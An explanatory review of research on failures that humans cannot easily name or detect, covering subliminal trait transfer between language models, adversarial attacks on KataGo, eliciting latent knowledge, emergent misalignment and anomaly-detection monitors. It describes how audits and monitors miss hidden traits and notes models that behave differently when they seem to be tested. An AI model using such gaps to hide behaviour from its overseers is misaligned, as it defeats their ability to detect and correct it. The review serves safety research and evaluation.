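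In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a preference to another through data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Their main experiments used an OpenAI training service that is no longer available, so van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the work on open models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

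The researchers told a teacher model that it loved pandas, for example, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter discarded any answer that was not a proper list. The researchers then trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. They trained a control student on lists from a teacher without that instruction. Then they asked both students to name their favourite animal.

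A filter that looks for mentions of pandas finds nothing in lists of numbers. Even a classifier trained to tell the panda teacher's lists from the control lists ranked a random panda list above a random control list only 53% of the time (an AUC of 0.53), where guessing would give 50%. Asking the student was far more effective. In the most striking case, from experiments with politicians, a Qwen student gave Donald Trump's name in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student.

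The effect was stronger for politicians than for animals, and one of the three models, Ministral 8B, showed almost none. Some Qwen students were less likely than the control to name their teacher's preferred animal.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found no sign of the animal in the original model's activations as it read the lists. They had some success with gradients, which indicate how training on the lists would change the model, but not when the teacher's preference came from a prompt. They admit that they would probably have missed the signal if they had not known which animal to look for.

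The machine-only concept here is the pattern in the numbers, which nobody can see or name, rather than the love of pandas. Even that pattern can be partly described. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for a prompt that would make the teacher's lists as probable as possible. For lists from a dog-loving teacher, two of the methods they compared produced prompts about loving dogs or puppies, while another returned gibberish.

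A further test reads the preference from the student's weights. The students in Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, learned through a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. The researchers found a direction **τ** in the original model's activations for each of 12,688 English words. They then scored each word by how strongly the adapter's changes Δ**W** to the model's matrices point along its direction:

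score = sum of ‖**τ** · Δ**W**‖² over the matrices.

The method ranked the hidden trait first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. Most misses were close, with "kitten" ahead of "cat" and "turquoise" ahead of "teal". When given 30 possible traits to choose from, the method put the right one first for 25 students, compared with 17 for the best method based on the students' own answers. Checking the mechanism was therefore more reliable than checking the outcome, at least for traits that correspond to English words.

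The method might fail for a trait that no English word describes, because it always ranks some word first, even for a student with no trait. Amjith and colleagues could tell students with a trait from those without one by comparing each student's highest score with the highest scores of ten students trained on neutral data. This comparison might also reveal an unnamed trait, but only if the trait lay partly along the direction of some word.

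### Asking the wrong question

Testing a student's answers shows what it learned only if the tester asks the right question, which can be hard to guess from the teacher's behaviour. Amjith and colleagues also trained three students on numbers from teachers that hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. When asked which animal they hated, two of the three almost never named a cat. A test for hatred of cats would have passed both, even though they had clearly learned something about cats.

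The trait can also change. In Zhao and Zhong (2026), *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, some students' preferences increased more for a related option than for the one their teacher favoured. Someone who tests only for the teacher's trait could miss this.

The form of the test matters too. Amjith and colleagues used their student models to interpret prompts for an image generator. The students that had learned an animal produced more pictures of it, but those that had learned a colour hardly changed the pictures, even though their text answers and weights still revealed the colour.

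In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) finds that no single audit works for every hidden trait. In one experiment, a student model picked up its teacher's tendency to agree with false statements, and none of the four audits detected it. Madl could still measure the tendency by comparing how readily the student agreed with false and true statements, but only because the trait was already known.

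Some defences need no description of what they guard against. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, penalised student models for departing from the original model's predictions, mostly early in training. When students learned from a teacher model's solutions to school maths problems, the penalty cut the average rise in the hidden preference from 3.32 to 0.85 percentage points. Maths accuracy rose by 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 without the penalty. One model, Llama 3 8B, lost more of its improvement, 7.3 points. The penalty applies to any departure from the original model's predictions, so it would also slow down desirable changes.

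### Race in X-rays

Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found a hidden signal that, unlike the trait in subliminal learning, no researcher had planted. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists cannot do by eye. On chest X-rays from several hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99.

No one could say what the networks were using. The researchers tested the obvious explanations, but body mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55 and the patients' diseases 0.61, so neither could account for the result. The networks also succeeded on parts of the image and on versions filtered so heavily that people could not recognise them as X-rays.

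The outcome was still easy to test for, because hospitals had recorded patients' race. Anyone with those records can also check whether a diagnostic system misses more disease in one group than in another, without knowing how the network tells the groups apart.

Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias*, found that the predictions depend partly on how a hospital takes and processes its images, so at least some of the unseen cue can be described in ordinary terms. Yang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found that diagnostic networks use demographic information as a shortcut. Correcting this made the networks fairer on data like their training data, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to other hospitals.

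The check worked because somebody thought to test for race and had the records to do it. Suppose a network instead does badly on a group nobody has identified. Of 10,000 patients with a disease, 200 belong to this group, and the network misses half of them and 5% of the rest. The overall miss rate is then 5.9%, and a hospital expecting 5% might not notice. A missed case is easy to describe in ordinary terms, but if nobody can describe the group, its high miss rate is hard to detect in the average.

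### Useful patterns that people overlook

A change too small for people to see can make an image classifier label a picture of a cat as a deer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) asked whether such changes exploit a flaw in a particular network or contain patterns that help predict what is in ordinary pictures.

Researchers took training images in ten categories and altered each one slightly so that a network would put it in the next category on the list. They changed the labels to match, so an altered cat was labeled "deer" and an altered dog "frog". To a person, every new label was wrong. The researchers then trained a second network on these images and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

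The network was right 43.7% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. If it had learned from the visible shapes, it would have called cats deer and dogs frogs, and been wrong almost every time. It must have learned from the tiny changes, which therefore contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of deer and frogs. When the researchers chose the new labels at random, accuracy was 63.3%, although some of that could have come from faint visible features. An ordinary network reached 95.3%.

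These patterns are among the best candidates for concepts that machines use and people lack, but later work has weakened the case. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li et al., 2023) found that the patterns are much less useful to networks trained by other methods, such as learning to fill in missing parts of an image. They may therefore reflect a particular way of training more than a general fact about pictures. People may also perceive them to some extent. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran et al., 2023), people saw pairs of slightly altered pictures and were asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. They chose the picture altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when neither picture showed a cat.

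The cause of adversarial examples is also still disputed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition makes networks vulnerable because a small change to the input can disturb several overlapping concepts at once. If they are right, an attack can succeed without involving an unfamiliar concept.

A person can see that a network has mistaken a cat for a deer without settling this dispute. Filtering out the trigger would require a description of the invisible pattern, but anyone who can recognise a cat can check the outcome. This advantage disappears when the network is better at the task than the person checking it.

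### Failures that do not occur during testing

Testers can recognise an outcome only if it happens while they are watching. If a failure occurs on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* random tests all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a failure occurs on one input in a million, 100,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing it, since (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905. Testers would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A service that handled 100 million requests a day would produce the failure about 100 times daily.

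Testers need far fewer tests if they know what triggers a failure. Suppose the failure occurs only in one kind of request, which makes up a thousandth of all requests, and appears in one in a thousand requests of that kind. If testers use only that kind, about 3,000 tests give the same 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the trigger is a machine-only concept, they cannot narrow the search this way. Even if the outcome is easy to name, they have to find it among millions of harmless answers.

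A tester who overlooks a trigger can miss a large effect, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers trained a Qwen student model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with a standing instruction that called the student ChatGPT. Under the same instruction, 97.9% of the student's answers about its favourite animal mentioned a wolf. Without any instruction, 13.0% did, compared with 8.9% for the original model. With Qwen's usual instruction, only 0.9% did. A tester who left out the instruction would have seen little change, and one who used Qwen's usual one might have concluded that the student disliked wolves.

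This trigger is easy to describe once found, but there was no obvious reason to suspect it. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when training changed all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. They consider subliminal learning an unstable way to transmit behaviour, which makes it less worrying in general but easier to overlook when it occurs.

The calculation also holds only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Pierucci and colleagues cite evidence that some models can often tell the two apart. In tests for scheming, explicit reasoning about being tested can reduce covert actions, and removing that reasoning can increase them. If a model fails only when it does not appear to be in a test, *p* is zero during testing, and more tests of the same kind will not help.

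The timing of a check can also matter. Yanagisawa and colleagues measured preferences throughout training and found that some rose sharply and later fell. A test at the end of training can miss such a spike. Missing it is harmless if the trait has really gone, but a developer who releases an earlier version of the model would need to test that version separately.

### Harm that people cannot recognise

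A check on outcomes also fails if a bad outcome looks good to the people judging it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), at the Alignment Research Center, call one version of this problem *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. The system predicts what the cameras will show after each possible plan, and people choose a plan based on whether they like the predicted images.

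A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The people watching would see a diamond and approve the plan. The harm is a simple theft, but they can't see it, even though the system may have to represent that the diamond is gone to predict the video accurately.

An obvious remedy is to train a reporter, a second network that reads the system's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People would train it on examples where they are confident of the answer. Two kinds of reporter could do well in this training. One translates what the system represents into human terms, while the other predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and gives that as its answer. The two would disagree about the thief's picture, but they agree whenever people are right, so the training examples cannot show which kind the training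 has produced.

Mistakes in the training data make matters worse. Suppose people label 10,000 examples and get 50 wrong because the video fooled them. The reporter that translates honestly will disagree with those 50 labels, while the one that imitates human judgement can match all 10,000, so training that rewards agreement with the labels favours the imitator. Extra cameras and more time for each decision would reduce labelling mistakes, but a plan could still deceive people despite these precautions.

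The problem can arise without a machine-only concept, because the theft and the fake picture are both easy to describe. But machine-only concepts could make it harder. The honest reporter has to translate the system's own terms to report whether the diamond is in the vault, and the system may not represent the vault as a set of familiar objects. If its terms are very different from human ones, learning to imitate a person's judgement may be easier than learning to translate.

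Evidence from simple cases is somewhat encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained language models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the models' activations could still often find the right answer. The best probes recovered 75% of the gap between truthful and untruthful answers, even on questions harder than those the probes were trained on.

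However, the researchers knew the right answers to all these questions, so they could measure how well the probes worked. The facts were also familiar, and the models had probably learned them in roughly human terms. The results suggest that a probe trained on easy questions can sometimes recover what a model has learned about harder ones, but not that it will do so when the model has learned something nobody can check.

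Some hidden outcomes become visible later. The owner of the diamond will eventually open the vault, just as doctors eventually find out that they missed a disease. These delayed checks can prevent a second failure of the same kind, but they come too late if the first one can't be undone.

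## Searching for failures that nobody has described

Developers can search for a hidden failure before it causes visible harm, without first describing it, and ask people to interpret the result afterwards. The search still needs something to guide it, such as a score, an earlier version of the model, a set of trusted examples or a rule of logic.

### An adversary trained only to win

The clearest success comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They did not specify what kind of mistake the adversary should look for.

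The adversary trained much as AlphaZero does, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies, so the researchers had to be able to run the network on any position but didn't need to see its weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, so they began with weaker versions from KataGo's training. Each time the adversary won often enough, they moved on to a stronger version or let KataGo search more.

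The first weakness it found was close to a technicality. The adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. Under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for a large area that still contained a few of the adversary's stones, which human players would normally agree are dead and remove. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

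They repeated the training against this protected version and got a very different adversary. It lures KataGo into building a large group of stones in the shape of a ring, then captures the whole group. It also beats KataGo without the protection:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
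| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

A visit is one step of the search. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so they could easily be off by 10 points, but more search clearly did not remove the weakness.

Amateurs can beat the adversary. It is a poor Go player that has found a serious fault in a very good one.

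### How people came to understand the weakness

In games it lost, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it. People who replayed the games could see what had gone wrong. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the Go server KGS, according to the project's page *Human games*. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players have since beaten several other top programs with the same strategy.

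KataGo's creator, David Wu, offers an explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Players use rules of thumb to judge whether a group of stones will survive. These rules nearly always work, but they fail when the group loops back on itself. Such loops are rare in KataGo's games against itself, so the network seems to apply to them what it learned from ordinary groups. People can make the same mistake at first, but they usually understand the problem quickly once someone explains it.

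The weakness therefore involves a concept in H − M, the set of concepts that people have and machines lack. This made the result unusually easy to interpret. If the same kind of search found a failure based on a machine-only concept, people would know that the failure existed but might not know what the lost games had in common.

### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with ring-shaped groups to start 0.08% of its training games. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against defended networks, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits per move.

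*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, so that KataGo learned from each new adversary. The other used a new Go program built on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that most Go programs use. Those networks process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods.

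| Defence | New attack | Win rate | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's training, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo's training, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo's training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a small group | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Ring around several groups | 78% | 65,536 |

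Every defence failed against a newly trained adversary, although some made attacks harder. The long ring won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The ring that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI.

The gift attack is a separate weakness. KataGo gives up two stones in an exchange where it would normally capture one back, but it can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. Tseng and colleagues find the mistake strange because the network's input marks moves forbidden by this rule, and the gift would not help KataGo even without the rule. A human expert can carry out the attack without knowing why the network makes the mistake.

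These results show the main limitation of the method. Once an adversary has found one way to win, training does little to push it toward others, so its success reveals a weakness but not how many more there are. Defending against a known attack usually takes little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, but building one would require a way to find attacks with less computing power.

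A different architecture may help too. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues combined convolutional and transformer layers and cut the attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. But they tested the network against Wang and colleagues' existing adversary, using 24 of its earlier games. The other defences also did well until someone trained an adversary against them.

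Wu reports that KataGo now evaluates most of the known ring positions correctly because its training includes many more of them. He considers the underlying problem "still unsolved", since rings can combine with other features of a position in too many ways for training to cover. A new, very strong network appeared on KataGo's training site in April 2026. None of the attacks described here targeted it, so they do not show how well it would resist attack.

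### Why a clear result matters

Wang and colleagues could automate the search because the rules of Go determine who has won. The adversary could therefore learn from an enormous number of games without anyone having to judge them. Go is also zero-sum, so a program that beats professionals must have a flaw if it loses to one that amateurs can beat, whatever the cause.

A language model's answers rarely have such a result. If researchers trained an adversary to write prompts that lead to bad answers, it would be rewarded for any answer that its judge marked as bad, including answers that the judge had misjudged. Even in Go, the approach's first success depended on a scoring rule that most players would consider irrelevant. The approach is more promising when software can detect the failure, for example when an agent enters a system it was told to leave alone.

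### Comparing a model before and after training

After the adversary found the weakness, Wang and colleagues used it to study KataGo's activations. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed a ring in one of them. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but a few groups differed strongly at layer 26. Training on ring positions had changed the same groups in a similar way. Comparing versions of a network can therefore help show where training changed it.

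Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI applied this kind of comparison to language models in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The OpenAI team also found this effect after training on other kinds of data, in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, and in models without safety training.

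To investigate the cause, the team used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's features before and after fine-tuning. They used the change in the features as evidence about the cause, whereas Schut and colleagues had used two versions of AlphaZero only to select positions.

The comparison revealed several features that the team associated with "misaligned personas". One, which they called a toxic persona, controlled the malicious behaviour most strongly and could be used to predict whether a model would show it. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its normal behaviour.

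The method can find a cause that researchers have not described, since nobody had to think of a toxic persona before the search. But the study explained a failure that people had already observed, which is much easier than finding an unknown one. The researchers knew which models to compare, and they could measure whether a feature increased or reduced the misbehaviour.

### How a feature gets onto the shortlist

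A follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), shows how much human judgement the procedure can involve. It averages each feature's strength over a model's text and ranks the features by how much that average has shifted. In each subject area, the 200 features that increased most are possible causes of the misalignment, and the 200 that decreased most are possible remedies, because amplifying them might restore what the training suppressed.

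The comparison is meant to cancel shifts that come only from the subject of the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training on bad medical advice raises the average strength of a feature for medical terms from 0.10 to 0.50, and that of a feature for mockery from 0.02 to 0.12. The medical feature changes more, but that change is not evidence of misalignment. If training on good medical advice raises the medical feature to 0.48 and leaves the mockery feature at 0.02, the two trained models differ by 0.02 on the medical feature and 0.10 on the mockery feature.

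The researchers then select features by hand, based on each feature's written explanation. They prioritise features for harmful content, deception, mockery or uncensored characters, and suppressed features for refusal, safety advice or empathy. They also favour features that appear in the rankings for several subjects. A machine-only concept could easily reach the top 200 and then drop out at this stage because its explanation made no sense or sounded harmless.

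Researchers could instead test all 400 candidates, whatever their labels. They would amplify or suppress each feature, collect 100 answers and measure how many were misaligned. This would take 40,000 answers per subject, which is feasible, and would keep any unnamed feature that had a strong effect. But it would still depend on a measure of misalignment. If nobody knew what the bad behaviour was, researchers would have a list of hundreds of changes and no way to tell which ones mattered.

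The choice of versions also limits what the method can find. As in the chess work, the comparison misses whatever both versions share, including any harmful tendency. An earlier checkpoint might lack the tendency, but it would also differ from the final model in many other ways, making the relevant change harder to pick out. The autoencoder may also have no feature for that change.

### Flagging outputs produced for unusual reasons

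Anomaly detection doesn't need an earlier version of the model. The Alignment Research Center proposed a form of it for problems like the diamond in the vault, where the system may predict an image of a diamond either for the usual reason, that the diamond is in place, or because of the thief's picture. A detector based on how the prediction usually comes about could flag the second case without any description of thieves or pictures.

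This approach is called mechanistic anomaly detection. It requires less than translating the system's knowledge into human terms, because the detector only has to report that the usual explanation no longer holds. Nobody has a complete explanation of why a large network produces its outputs, so experiments use statistical patterns in the activations instead.

Mallen and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, tested this on their models that answered wrongly when the prompt mentioned "Bob" and correctly when it mentioned "Alice". The researchers used easy questions with Alice as the trusted set. For each question, they collected the outputs of probes at every layer in a list **x**. They then calculated the average list **μ** and a matrix **Σ**, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The anomaly score of a new example is its Mahalanobis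 distance from the average:

distance = √((**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)).

Suppose there are only two probes. Both average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they normally rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average on an ordinary graph, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9, because one probe is very rarely high while the other is low. The method can therefore detect an unusual combination of readings even when neither reading is unusual alone.

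The fit used no examples of Bob's wrong answers, yet the score distinguished hard questions with Bob from hard questions with Alice with an AUC of 0.94. The test was demanding because the trusted set contained only easy questions, so both groups differed from it. However, the probes were designed to find the right answer, and the failure was giving wrong ones. People had in effect chosen where the detector would search, although they had not specified what an anomaly would look like.

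Later results were less consistent. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many internal features and scoring rules on such models. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks, so a developer facing an unknown failure would not know which one to use. Johnston and colleagues think that the technique may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

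### Unusual does not mean harmful

A model may do something for an unusual reason because the request is unusual. A question in a rare language, a question about a new scientific result, or a good new idea could produce activations far from the trusted set. A detector fitted to ordinary attacking plans might well flag AlphaZero's surprising but correct queen move to c1.

Even a good detector would produce many such false alarms. Suppose 100 out of a million outputs are harmful, and the detector's scores for harmful and harmless outputs follow bell curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.94. At a threshold where 1% of harmless outputs trigger an alarm, the detector would catch about 45 harmful outputs and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would have to examine more than 200 alarms for each real failure. They might also examine a real failure and see nothing wrong if it depended on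 a machine-only concept.

False alarms matter less when they lead only to a minor precaution. Johnston and colleagues propose using anomaly detection to find suspicious training examples, which developers could investigate or simply discard. Losing 1% of the harmless examples would probably do little damage, and nobody would have to understand the anomalies. Blocking 1% of a hospital system's diagnoses would matter more, especially if they were mostly the rare cases in which doctors needed help.

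A failure can also be harmful without being unusual. If a model has always flattered its users, it will do so in the trusted set too, and the detector will treat flattery as normal. The trusted set has to be free of the failure, which is hard to guarantee when nobody knows what the failure is. Limiting the trusted set to easy cases that people can check reduces this risk, but makes difficult cases look more anomalous.

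### A direction that follows the rules of logic

A search can also aim at a logical property, such as the rule that if a statement is true, its negation is false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) used this rule to look for what a language model represents as true, without labels showing which statements are true.

Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes–no question into a pair of statements. For example, one version might contain the question "Is Paris in France?" with the answer "Yes" and the other the same question with "No". The researchers run both versions through the model and train a probe on the activations. It gives a probability *p*⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and *p*⁻ that the "No" version is. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

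(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term favors probes that give one version a probability near zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. If the probe gives both versions a 0.9 probability of being true, the loss is 1.45.

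A probe that gives 0.1 and 0.9 has the same loss as one that gives 0.9 and 0.1, so someone has to decide which end of the direction means "true". A probe could also get a low loss by detecting whether a statement contains "Yes" or "No". To prevent this, the method first subtracts the average activations of all "Yes" versions from the activations of each one, and does the same for the "No" versions.

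Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. It also remained accurate when prompts encouraged a model to give wrong answers. If the method worked on a model that had more knowledge than its users, they could compare the model's answers with what it represents as true. A mismatch would be a sign that an answer might be false. Users could check any subject that they could put into a yes–no question, even if nobody had thought to test for false answers there.

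### Other features pass the same test

Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that any property a question either has or lacks, such as mentioning an animal, can satisfy the formula as truth does. Suppose the probe gives *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for questions that mention an animal, and *p*⁺ = 0 and *p*⁻ = 1 for the rest. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero for every pair, even though the probe's output doesn't indicate which answers are right.

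This proof shows that such a probe can exist, but not that training will find it. A probe that uses a single direction can separate the questions this way only if the network's activations allow it. In experiments, Farquhar and colleagues found that the method sometimes picked up another prominent feature instead of the right answer, such as the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt. Its earlier success may have depended on the right answer being the most prominent remaining difference between the two versions of a question.

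A later method, from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), is meant to remove these distractions. It groups similar pairs and subtracts each group's averages instead of the averages over all pairs. Suppose the difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions contains +**d** for questions about animals and −**d** for an equal number of other questions. These cancel out over all questions, so subtracting the overall average leaves **d** in place for the probe to find. The average within the animal group contains +**d**, so subtracting it removes the distraction.

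Subtracting each group's average improves the probes' accuracy when a distracting feature is present, but it would also remove the signal for truth if every question in a group had the answer "yes". The method doesn't solve the reporter's problem in the vault example either, because a person's beliefs can satisfy the same logic as the information encoded in the model.

More logical rules would narrow the search further. For example, if "A and B" is true, A and B must each be true. But the beliefs of a careful but mistaken person would also follow this rule, so logic alone cannot establish that a direction represents truth. Researchers also have to test the direction on questions with known answers and on cases where popular belief is wrong.

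### What each method requires

The methods avoid describing a failure in advance, but each depends on something else that developers may not have:

| | Training an adversary | Comparing versions | Anomaly detection | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to internals | The network's outputs for any input | Activations of both versions | Activations | Activations |
| Earlier version | Helpful for training | Essential | No | No |
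| Trusted reference set | No | No, but both versions need comparable inputs | Essential | No, but it needs yes–no questions |
| Measurable outcome | Essential | Needed to tell which changes matter | Needed to test the detector | Needed to test the direction |
| Person to interpret | To explain the failure | To choose and name features | To judge the alarms | To check what the direction means |

An outside tester who can only send inputs and read outputs could use an adversary but none of the other three. Some systems can be beaten without even that access, by an adversary trained against a different system. The adversary trained on KataGo won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, without further training. In this case, human understanding transferred much better than the adversary's skill. Pelrine, who understood the idea behind the attack, won six of nine games against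 Leela Zero with 4,096 visits.

People also interpret failures at different stages of the search. In Go, the failure was clear before anyone interpreted it, because under the rules the program had lost. When researchers compare versions of a model and select features by their explanations, they interpret earlier, and can miss a real cause if nobody can make sense of it. An anomaly detector can raise an alarm without an interpretation, but someone usually has to decide whether the anomaly matters.

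The methods could make up for some of each other's gaps. An anomaly detector could choose a few thousand unusual outputs from millions, and outcome tests could then show which ones did harm. Researchers could compare the activations in the harmful cases with those in similar harmless ones, as Wang and colleagues did with the two Go positions, and test whether changing the features that differ prevents the harm. They could name the features afterwards, as Pierucci and colleagues suggest. But this would work only if the detector selected at least some harmful cases and the outcome tests could detect the harm.
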